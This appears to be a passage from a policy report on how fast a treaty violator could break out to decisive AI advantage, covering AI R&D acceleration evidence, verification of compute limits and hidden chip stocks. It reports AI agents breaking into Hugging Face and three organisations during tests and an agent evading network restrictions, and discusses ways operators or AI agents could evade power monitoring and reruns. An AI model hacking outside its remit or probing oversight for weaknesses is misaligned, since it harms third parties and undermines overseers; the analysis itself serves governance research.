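In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated these measurements with a test set that included longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, it would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months.

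The trend describes tasks with checkable answers, and the models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research needs both kinds of work. A developer can quickly test whether code runs but may wait months to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing.

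### What developers see in their own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, gives success rates for AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task step by step with little supervision. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Among tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models.

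The writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit the forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculated that agents at OpenAI and Google succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 and nine minutes, respectively. Extrapolations from test scores gave lengths 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's 80% figure had grown far more slowly since June than the forecasts predicted.

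Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of success rate. An S-shaped curve drawn through OpenAI's four percentages puts the task length for 50% success at about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curve, the task length for 80% success rose only from 13 to 16 minutes. That calculation is rough because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported, but it agrees with Naam's number. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

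The relevant success rate depends on the work. A violator can accept 50% success when it can easily check results and try again. It needs much higher reliability to leave agents unsupervised on a long project, because one unnoticed mistake can ruin all the later work.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. They studied data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. They found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to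 2.8).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

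Lorica notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before 2025, in which case some of its later speed was catching up. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding does not directly contradict METR's, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without scaling up its training runs faster.

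OpenAI's own figures show a much smaller speedup, of about 17%. Its internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI calculated from late 2024, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made checking harder but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis by the company.

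Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company reaches when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, so it had not yet found a sustained doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

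In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the acceleration is clear only when one counts Anthropic's unreleased models. A treaty inspector who sees only released models could therefore start counting breakout time months too late.

### Whether the acceleration would feed on itself

A lasting doubling of the pace of AI development would be serious but predictable. A violator could gain a decisive advantage much sooner if each new model sped up work on the next and the pace kept rising.

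In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the overall pace of AI progress had doubled, AI would already have sped up researchers far more than twofold. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and METR found that compute was not growing faster than before. If better algorithms had supplied half of earlier progress, they would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they had supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

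Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experimental compute count equally, so tripling output on the same chips takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Her range of two to three therefore becomes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks AI must now be speeding up labour by around ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

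OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That implies a far smaller number, since a team that does equally well with 60% of its people gets about 1.7 times as much labour from each of them. In Cotra's model, this would make algorithms improve 1.3 times as fast and speed up overall progress by about 15%, close to the 17% rise in OpenAI's index. The match may be a coincidence, and the researchers may have assumed they could still use weaker tools. But the gap between 1.7 and 12 is too large to ignore, and neither company measured the effect directly.

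Even a large speed-up in AI research can fade. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets a violator run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If labour accounts for half of the input to research, this multiplies research output by √2, or about 1.41. But each doubling also makes the next one harder to find. Progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than 1.41 times as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

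Small differences in how fast research requirements grow can change the timeline by years. If the first doubling takes six months and each one needs 1.2 times as much research as the one before, ten doublings take about 32 months. If each needs 1.7 times as much, they take 13 years. The model leaves out new chips and improvements in the quality of the AI researchers, both of which would help the violator.

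METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its current view, according to the summary of its findings reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's view, so outsiders cannot tell which of the two cases above is closer to the truth.

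### Fast and slow forecasts

Cotra's fast forecast, a simple extrapolation, is that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Using a similar extrapolation, thezvi forecasts that AI will fully automate its own improvement in less than a year. Both forecasts assume that the measured doubling is real, that AI caused it, and that judgment and experiments do not become the new limit on progress. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher later, by March 2028, but meeting that goal still depends on its agents learning to do work they now often fail at.

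Naam's slower view assumes that success on messy internal tasks predicts research ability better than test scores do. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Europe report, concluded that AI able to match people at most economically useful mental work could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It combined surveys and models with a check for shortages of compute, data or new algorithms. Its review ended in November 2025, so it does not cover the acceleration that METR measured. Most people who expected slow progress in 2026 have had to revise their forecasts. That is a reason to give the fast view some weight, but most of their surprises came from tasks with checkable answers.

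A violator's breakout time also depends on how fast its rivals are progressing. If an agreement halts everyone else's progress, a violator working at twice the historical pace gains two years' worth of progress each year and builds a five-year lead in two and a half years. If its rivals kept working at the historical pace, it would need five years, so the other parties' compliance halves the violator's breakout time in this example. Whether a five-year lead would be decisive is unknown.

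### Turning a model into power

Cyber power is probably the quickest to obtain, because software needs no factory and a violator can copy an agent as many times as its chips allow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. A violator with stronger agents could attack many networks within days. It could also sabotage rival AI projects, which would widen its lead.

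Encryption may be another early target. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, compares a team of six mathematicians with AI agents looking for ways to factor large numbers, which would break widely used encryption. The team might produce one promising idea a year for about a million dollars. Agents could generate and test a thousand in minutes for a few hundred dollars. The agents would have this advantage only on problems whose answers are easy to check. The comparison is also weak evidence about factoring in particular, since all thousand ideas could fail.

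A successful break-in would not by itself give a violator a decisive advantage. Defenders can disconnect systems, repair the flaws and restore data from copies, and a rival with a comparable model can search for the same flaws before the violator uses them. To prevail by hacking alone, a violator would have to disable a rival's armed forces, including its nuclear forces, before anyone could repair the damage. A fair guess is that this would take weeks to months if the flaws already exist and defenders respond slowly. If defenders respond well, the violator may never succeed.

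Economic power would take longer to build. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed national security leaders, who often named adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, said AI's impact on armed forces depends mainly on how they assimilate it. Companies also have difficulty adopting AI. Even if AI made a country's economy grow ten percentage points a year faster than its rival's, its economy would take about seven years to double in size relative to the rival's.

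### Physical force

Nuclear weapons are the main reason a lead in AI might not be decisive. A country that can still destroy its rival's cities can resist, however good the rival's software is. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considered what it would take to remove that threat by destroying almost all of another country's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack and intercepting the rest, and estimated a breakout time of two to five years from a sufficient AI lead.

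An attacker would have to find the few submarines at sea, hit missile silos before their owners could launch, and stop whatever survived. Missile defence is the hardest part. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success. If those chances are independent, the United States needs six interceptors to be 99% sure of stopping one missile, so the whole force could reliably stop about seven. One modern Russian missile submarine carries 16 missiles. The attack Pimpale describes would use thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

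The estimate is set in the mid-2030s and assumes that AI does most office work and programming, and that only the United States or China has the money, factories and chips to try for a decisive advantage. It also assumes that the attack comes in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and mobile launchers are in their garages. Pimpale treats the analysis as qualitative, since much of the necessary information is secret, and does not ask whether a government would choose to try.

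Physical work limits how much AI can shorten such a project. If AI did 70% of a ten-year weapons programme instantly, the remaining building and testing would still take three years. A ten-year programme could shrink to two to five years only if the building and testing that AI cannot speed up took no more than 20% to 50% of the original ten years. This seems optimistic for a constellation of 100,000 interceptors, which nobody has built before. Unless the violator disguised the constellation, other countries would see it going up and could respond by building more weapons or keeping more submarines at sea.

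Generous and colleagues worry that if AI made science move much faster, an attacker might find a way around missile submarines and nuclear warheads before their owners could change them. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI that speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have reached the point it would otherwise reach in 2130, about fifty years after the Columbia class is due to retire. The navy would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 Columbia-class boats.

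Jason Pruet helped write both papers, so they don't support each other independently. The tenfold figure is a thought experiment. The argument also applies to the attacker. An AI may find a method to detect submarines very quickly, but using it requires sensors across the oceans, which also take years to build. The defender is at a disadvantage only if the attacker needs less new equipment than the defender does, as it would if the attacker found a flaw in the defender's warning system.

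### Plausible breakout times

Of the ranges below, only Pimpale's two to five years is a published estimate of conversion time. The others are rough inferences from the evidence above. Adding the times together could overstate the total, because a violator could start building weapons or planning cyberattacks while its research was still speeding up.

| Stage and route | Plausible time | Main assumption |
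|---|---|---|
| Acquisition, with a model already in hand | None to a few weeks | The violator runs a dangerous model already, or steals one and has chips to run it |
| Acquisition, with a new training run | One to six months | It has the chips, data and staff of a leading developer |
| Acceleration, fast | Under a year | AI caused the doubling at Anthropic, and each improvement speeds up the next |
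| Acceleration, steady | Two to three years for a five-year lead | Research stays at twice the old pace while rivals stand still |
| Acceleration, slow | Five years to more than a decade | Judgment, experiments or harder problems limit what AI researchers can do |
| Conversion by cyberattack | Weeks to months | Serious flaws exist, and defenders cannot repair them in time |
| Conversion by economic growth | Seven years or more | The violator's economy grows ten points a year faster than its rival's |
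| Conversion by physical force, fast | Two to five years | AI does most of the design work, and factories can build defences cheaply |
| Conversion by physical force, slow | More than a decade | Building and testing take as long as they do for submarines and warheads now |

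## Breaking an AI limit inside a declared data centre

An operator of a declared data centre already has the chips, electricity and staff for a large training run, so it can start breaking a limit on the day it decides to. Like Iran's centrifuges at Natanz, AI chips can do both permitted and forbidden work, such as running a chatbot in the morning and training a forbidden model in the afternoon.

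Most of the world's AI chips would probably be in declared sites. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, estimated in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because developers cannot do without it. Inspectors can also count chips and lock them up, which is harder to do with data and code because they fit on a disk.

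### The draft agreement from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a treaty text in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition with these limits on training:

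| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Before a training run in the monitored range, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and could ask for copies of the model during training. The treaty body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

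Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. It would then update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because such a cluster would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP but two years to reach the ban threshold of 10<sup>24</sup>.

The cap is low. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, took roughly four and five times as much compute. The drafters wanted a buffer, and they expected the cap to become looser over time because better methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose training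 much more efficient.

If inspectors cannot tell what a site's chips are doing, it requires the operator to switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. A data centre that is off draws almost no power, so this is the easiest rule to verify.

### What could reveal a breach

As at Natanz, an open breach would be obvious at once, and a concealed one is harder to deal with. For example, the operator of a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could claim to run only existing models for customers while secretly using some of the chips for training.

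Resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would notice physical changes within hours or days. They could see the cables between chips, though not what the chips were calculating. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. The draft lets the treaty body limit those connections, so the operator would have to rewire the building on camera before it could train a large model efficiently. This barrier may weaken if developers become able to train large models across distant sites with little loss. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published in July 2025, plans for that possibility.

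Power meters and heat sensors would take readings continuously. Inspectors would add up the operator's declared work, estimate the power it should have used, and compare that with the meter readings. They could notice a large gap within a day or so, but a careful violator would keep the gap within the measurement error.

Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for their thresholds, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a day. If the comparison is accurate to 5%, the operator can divert 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day unnoticed and pass the 10<sup>24</sup> cap in just over two days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 230 days. With 1% accuracy, the same runs would take 12 days and more than three years. For the same percentage error, an operator can divert more unnoticed at a bigger site, as in uranium enrichment.

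Inspectors could also attach network taps to the cables between chips. The taps would record the data the chips exchange, and analysts would check whether it matched the declared work. Security features inside the chips could log which programs ran, and some proposed versions would let the treaty's council disable the chips remotely.

Inspectors can expose a false description of declared work by rerunning some of it. While a job runs, the equipment records a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the code, the data and the model weights. The string does not reveal the files, but if the operator later presents different ones, their string will not match. Inspectors choose random pieces of declared work, and the operator supplies the files for them to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. That centre repeats the calculation. If 5% of the declared pieces are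 false, 60 random reruns have a 95% chance of including at least one. The size of the declared data centre makes almost no difference to that figure.

Reruns cannot find work that the operator never declared, so inspectors also need the power readings or the taps to show that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking the declared work and checking that nothing was left out as separate goals, and adds a third, showing that there are no hidden data centres.

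Finally, a large training run needs many people, and one of them might talk. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage as three of their six layers of verification. A tip could arrive before the run starts, but it might also never come.

### Checks during a run and audits after it

Cameras, cable limits, meters and remote locks work during training. Audits, which consist of reruns and studies of stored records, may come anywhere from an hour to several months later. Harack and colleagues say governments would have to negotiate this delay, because some would want one to protect secrets. An army, for example, might accept an audit of last quarter's computing but not of this morning's. Each week of delay that negotiators allow adds a week to the detection delay for anything that only an audit can find.

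Inspectors also need time to get from an alarm to convincing evidence. A power reading that is 6% too high may come from a faulty meter or a hot day, and the operator will probably blame one of these. A fair guess is that a working system would raise an alarm within a day or two and that inspectors would take one to three weeks to confirm or dismiss it. Heinonen allowed three months or more at Natanz. Inspectors at a data centre would be quicker because no laboratory has to process samples, but the operator can dispute the findings for just as long.

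### What exists and what needs years of work

Most of the technical checks are not ready. Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues thought that states could probably get round the checks on and around the chips until researchers solved several problems, including how to predict the power a given job should use and how to detect data that an operator has designed to fool a rerun.

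The table combines their judgements with those of Scher and colleagues. The times in the second column are rough estimates.

| Check | When it would reveal a breach | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Within hours of a restart | Available now |
| Inspectors and cameras | Hours to days, for physical changes | Available now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | At any time, or never | Could start quickly, with uncertain results |
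| Power and heat sensors | About a day, for a large diversion | Meters exist, but reliable analysis does not |
| Network taps | Hours to days | Perhaps months to build, longer to trust |
| Security features in today's chips | During the run or soon after | On some leading chips, and states can probably defeat them |
| New security features in chips | During the run, or before it | Two to five years to develop, then more to install |
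| Rerunning declared work | Days to months after the run | Needs a neutral data centre and better methods |

Harack and colleagues think specialists could design, build and deploy devices outside the chips in as little as several months. That looks optimistic, because Baker and colleagues say nobody has yet shown how to analyse the recorded traffic reliably. The estimate of months seems to cover the hardware, while the estimates of years seem to cover building the confidence a rival government would need before staking its security on the results. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips with internal features in one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

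Scher and colleagues call verification practical today, which seems to contradict the Oxford report. The disagreement is mostly about whether governments would shut down every data centre that inspectors cannot understand. If they would, they can have an agreement they can check now, but keeping their commercial AI services running at full speed would require technology that does not exist yet. Few governments would agree to such a shutdown unless they were already very frightened.

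The draft is weaker on the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought this mattered little, because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that judgement is out of date. If today's models can do much of the research, an operator could make progress towards a breakout while appearing to run a permitted service.

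### How long the forbidden run would take

The length of a run depends on the compute it needs and the number of chips. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 works in a low-precision format that doubles its speed but is busy only half the time, so each performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful FLOP a second. Then

length of run in seconds = total FLOP / (number of H100-equivalents × 10<sup>15</sup>)

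| H100-equivalents | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (the cap) | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

A large data centre could therefore pass the cap within a single inspector's shift. The cap is far below the level that Scher and colleagues expect to be dangerous with 2025 methods, so a fast breach is less serious than it would otherwise be. The 3.67% enrichment limit for Iran is similar, because a state could break it long before it had a bomb.

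Large training runs usually last for months. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of compute as thousands of chips working for multiple months. Developers choose how long a run lasts, and when they get more chips, they tend to train a bigger model instead of finishing the same one sooner. A violator in a hurry could use extra chips to finish sooner. It could also continue training a model it already had, which would take less compute than starting again.

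Suppose the violator wants a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which takes about 12 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors have convincing evidence after a week. The other parties then have five days to stop the run. If they need a month, the violator finishes its model nearly four weeks before they act. But a finished model is not yet a decisive advantage. If the violator still needs a year of faster research to gain one, the other parties will have most of that year left when they act.

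Scher and colleagues considered the objection that leaving the chips in place makes breakout time too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, they write, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and because they were optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. The draft lets the coalition cap yearly chip production to stop any country from building a stock for a quick breakout. It also gathers chips into fewer places, where others could disable them more easily.

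### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks some AI agreements would make breakout faster every year they lasted. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he criticises *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the United States and China. Under that plan, the two countries would stop most progress in AI software in about 2030, just before AI could rapidly improve itself, but keep building data centres. Davidson compares the extra chips to tinder stacked inside a city with a fire at its gates. If the deal broke down, the owners could redirect permitted chips to forbidden research at once.

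He takes his numbers from the plan itself. Total compute grows about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes AI's self-improvement about five times as fast, so

speed-up = 5<sup>log₁₀(growth in compute)</sup>

Compute growth of 100 times by 2033 gives a speed-up of 5<sup>2</sup>, or 25, so self-improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks. Growth of 10,000 times by 2040 gives 5<sup>4</sup>, or about 600, and the same work would take less than a day. The 2040 figure is uncertain even if the formula is right, because the plan gives a range for compute growth after 2033. Applying the formula to both ends of that range gives a speed-up of roughly 240 to 1,600 times.

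Software adds to the problem. Under the plan, companies would publish new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A violator could immediately start using all the banned ones.

Suppose other governments need nine days to detect a violation and 30 days to respond. With a breakout time of one year, the warning margin is 365 − 9 − 30 = 326 days. In 2033, when the breakout time is 15 days, the margin is 15 − 9 − 30 = −24 days. By 2040, the breakout takes less than the nine days needed for detection.

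A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that compute is not the only input to research, because some experiments take a week however many chips are available. This is a strong objection to the most extreme numbers. If a tenth of the year is waiting that more chips cannot shorten, the breakout takes at least 36 days. In 2033 it would take about 50 days, which leaves a margin of 11 days under the same assumptions. Even then, the plan works only if detection and response both stay quick, and nobody knows whether the unavoidable waiting is a tenth of the work or a thousandth.

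Davidson acknowledges that the AI Futures Project had anticipated the problem, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones. The project's answer is a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. A government that detected a breach would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan added that research on legal compute would be "highly regulated and totally transparent", so a violator could not easily start unnoticed.

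Davidson doubts that detection would be fast enough. A violator with millions of expert-level AI agents could have them look for weaknesses in the monitoring system, and could copy its model weights elsewhere just before the bombing. He proposes that AI systems everywhere carry safeguards against this kind of work. He worries most that governments would not carry out the threat. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

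Davidson would rather stop building chips and let software improve slowly. One drawback is that new software could leak to secret projects, while chips are much harder to pass on. He also thinks adding compute is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than improving software. He is unsure which plan is better, but prefers to start with fewer chips. Governments could add more later, but would be very reluctant to destroy a valuable stock.

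The weight of his objection depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled race is almost certain to kill everyone loses little if a failed deal speeds up the race. For someone who puts the danger at 10% and expects a shortage of chips to slow AI's self-improvement, the extra compute could cause the disaster the plan was meant to prevent.

### How late developers noticed their own agents

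In 2026, AI companies were late to learn of several unauthorised actions by their own agents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's detection delay was nine days from the start of the attack.

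Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure therefore came about three to four months after the earliest tests, though Anthropic may have known for part of that time. OpenAI was quicker in September, when an agent evaded network restrictions on the 20th and the company had reported it by the 25th, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

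These companies had full access to their own computers and no reason to hide the actions from themselves. An inspector would see less, and the operator might try to mislead them. However, a training run on thousands of chips leaves a much larger trace than a few misbehaving agents, and treaty inspectors would be looking for it. The incidents are best read as a reason not to assume that detection takes hours. After nine days, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents would be three-quarters finished.

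### Outside checks in December 2026

No agreement in force in December 2026 gives foreign inspectors the right to measure a data centre's power use, tap its network or rerun its work. The closest outside checks on leading developers are voluntary and examine models and company practices. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are the most thorough published example, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish.

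In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with the White House, described in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls and an external auditor, but no court can enforce it. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

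Governments have not built the tools for anything stricter. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that a US government centre and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology, set up test sites for the hardware, and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre.

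## A training run in a hidden data centre

Inspectors can install cameras, power meters and network taps only in buildings they know about. A government that left some of its AI chips out of the register could train a forbidden model on them, and none of the checks at declared sites would reveal it. It would also skip the slowest part of Iraq's and Iran's hidden nuclear programmes, which was building the enrichment machines, because AI chips are ready for use when they arrive. The danger therefore depends largely on how many chips a government could hide.

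### How many chips could go missing

One way to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster is to subtract the chips that investigators can match to an owner from the world total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does this with data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million (78%) to a company and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder. That would leave about a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

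The limit is weaker than it looks, because inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres holding about 15% of the chips, or three million, though it looked only for large sites. The most likely violator of a treaty is also a government, which could press a well-known company to leave chips out of its declaration. Inspectors could then learn from ownership records whom to question, but not where the chips are.

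The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the flow from both ends. For chips leaving legal supply chains, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for unnoticed smuggling. Epoch AI guessed that outsiders notice about a quarter of smuggling, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion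 and 33% of corporate fraud. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI used 38 to 150 for that year. It assumed a typical dealer sells between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that dealers handle about 82% of the trade. This gave a higher median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

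Epoch AI combined the two results by averaging thousands of random draws from each. This narrows the range, so the combined figure looks more certain than either result. The evidence is also thin, since two cases account for almost nine tenths of the alleged chips and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Still, an earlier estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, is well within Epoch AI's range.

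Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres that satellites can photograph and that China would have to declare under a treaty. But the American government has no reliable sales record for these chips, so it would find it harder to notice if China left some out of its declaration.

The AI Futures Project made a similar estimate for Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In the scenario, the deal begins in 2029, and the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of that year. The project's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The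 median is about 1.5 million, which doesn't account for the chance that somebody finds the covert project later.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's summary of the scenario, explains how the governments reduce the hidden share to about 1%. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, officials account for every company that holds more than 0.001% of world compute, about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1% of sales remain untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners had scrapped the chips. Satellite images then help locate half of these, and both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest. The scenario is fictional, and no government has tried these steps on this scale.

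The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives a slightly higher figure. His *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the project expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% untracked. Alexander calls the deal "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman disputes this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, pointing out that each government would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its compute, as well as the inspectors and their equipment.

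| Source | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million chips | Chips worldwide that investigators might fail to match to an owner |
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents | Chips China could hide from a deal in 2029 |

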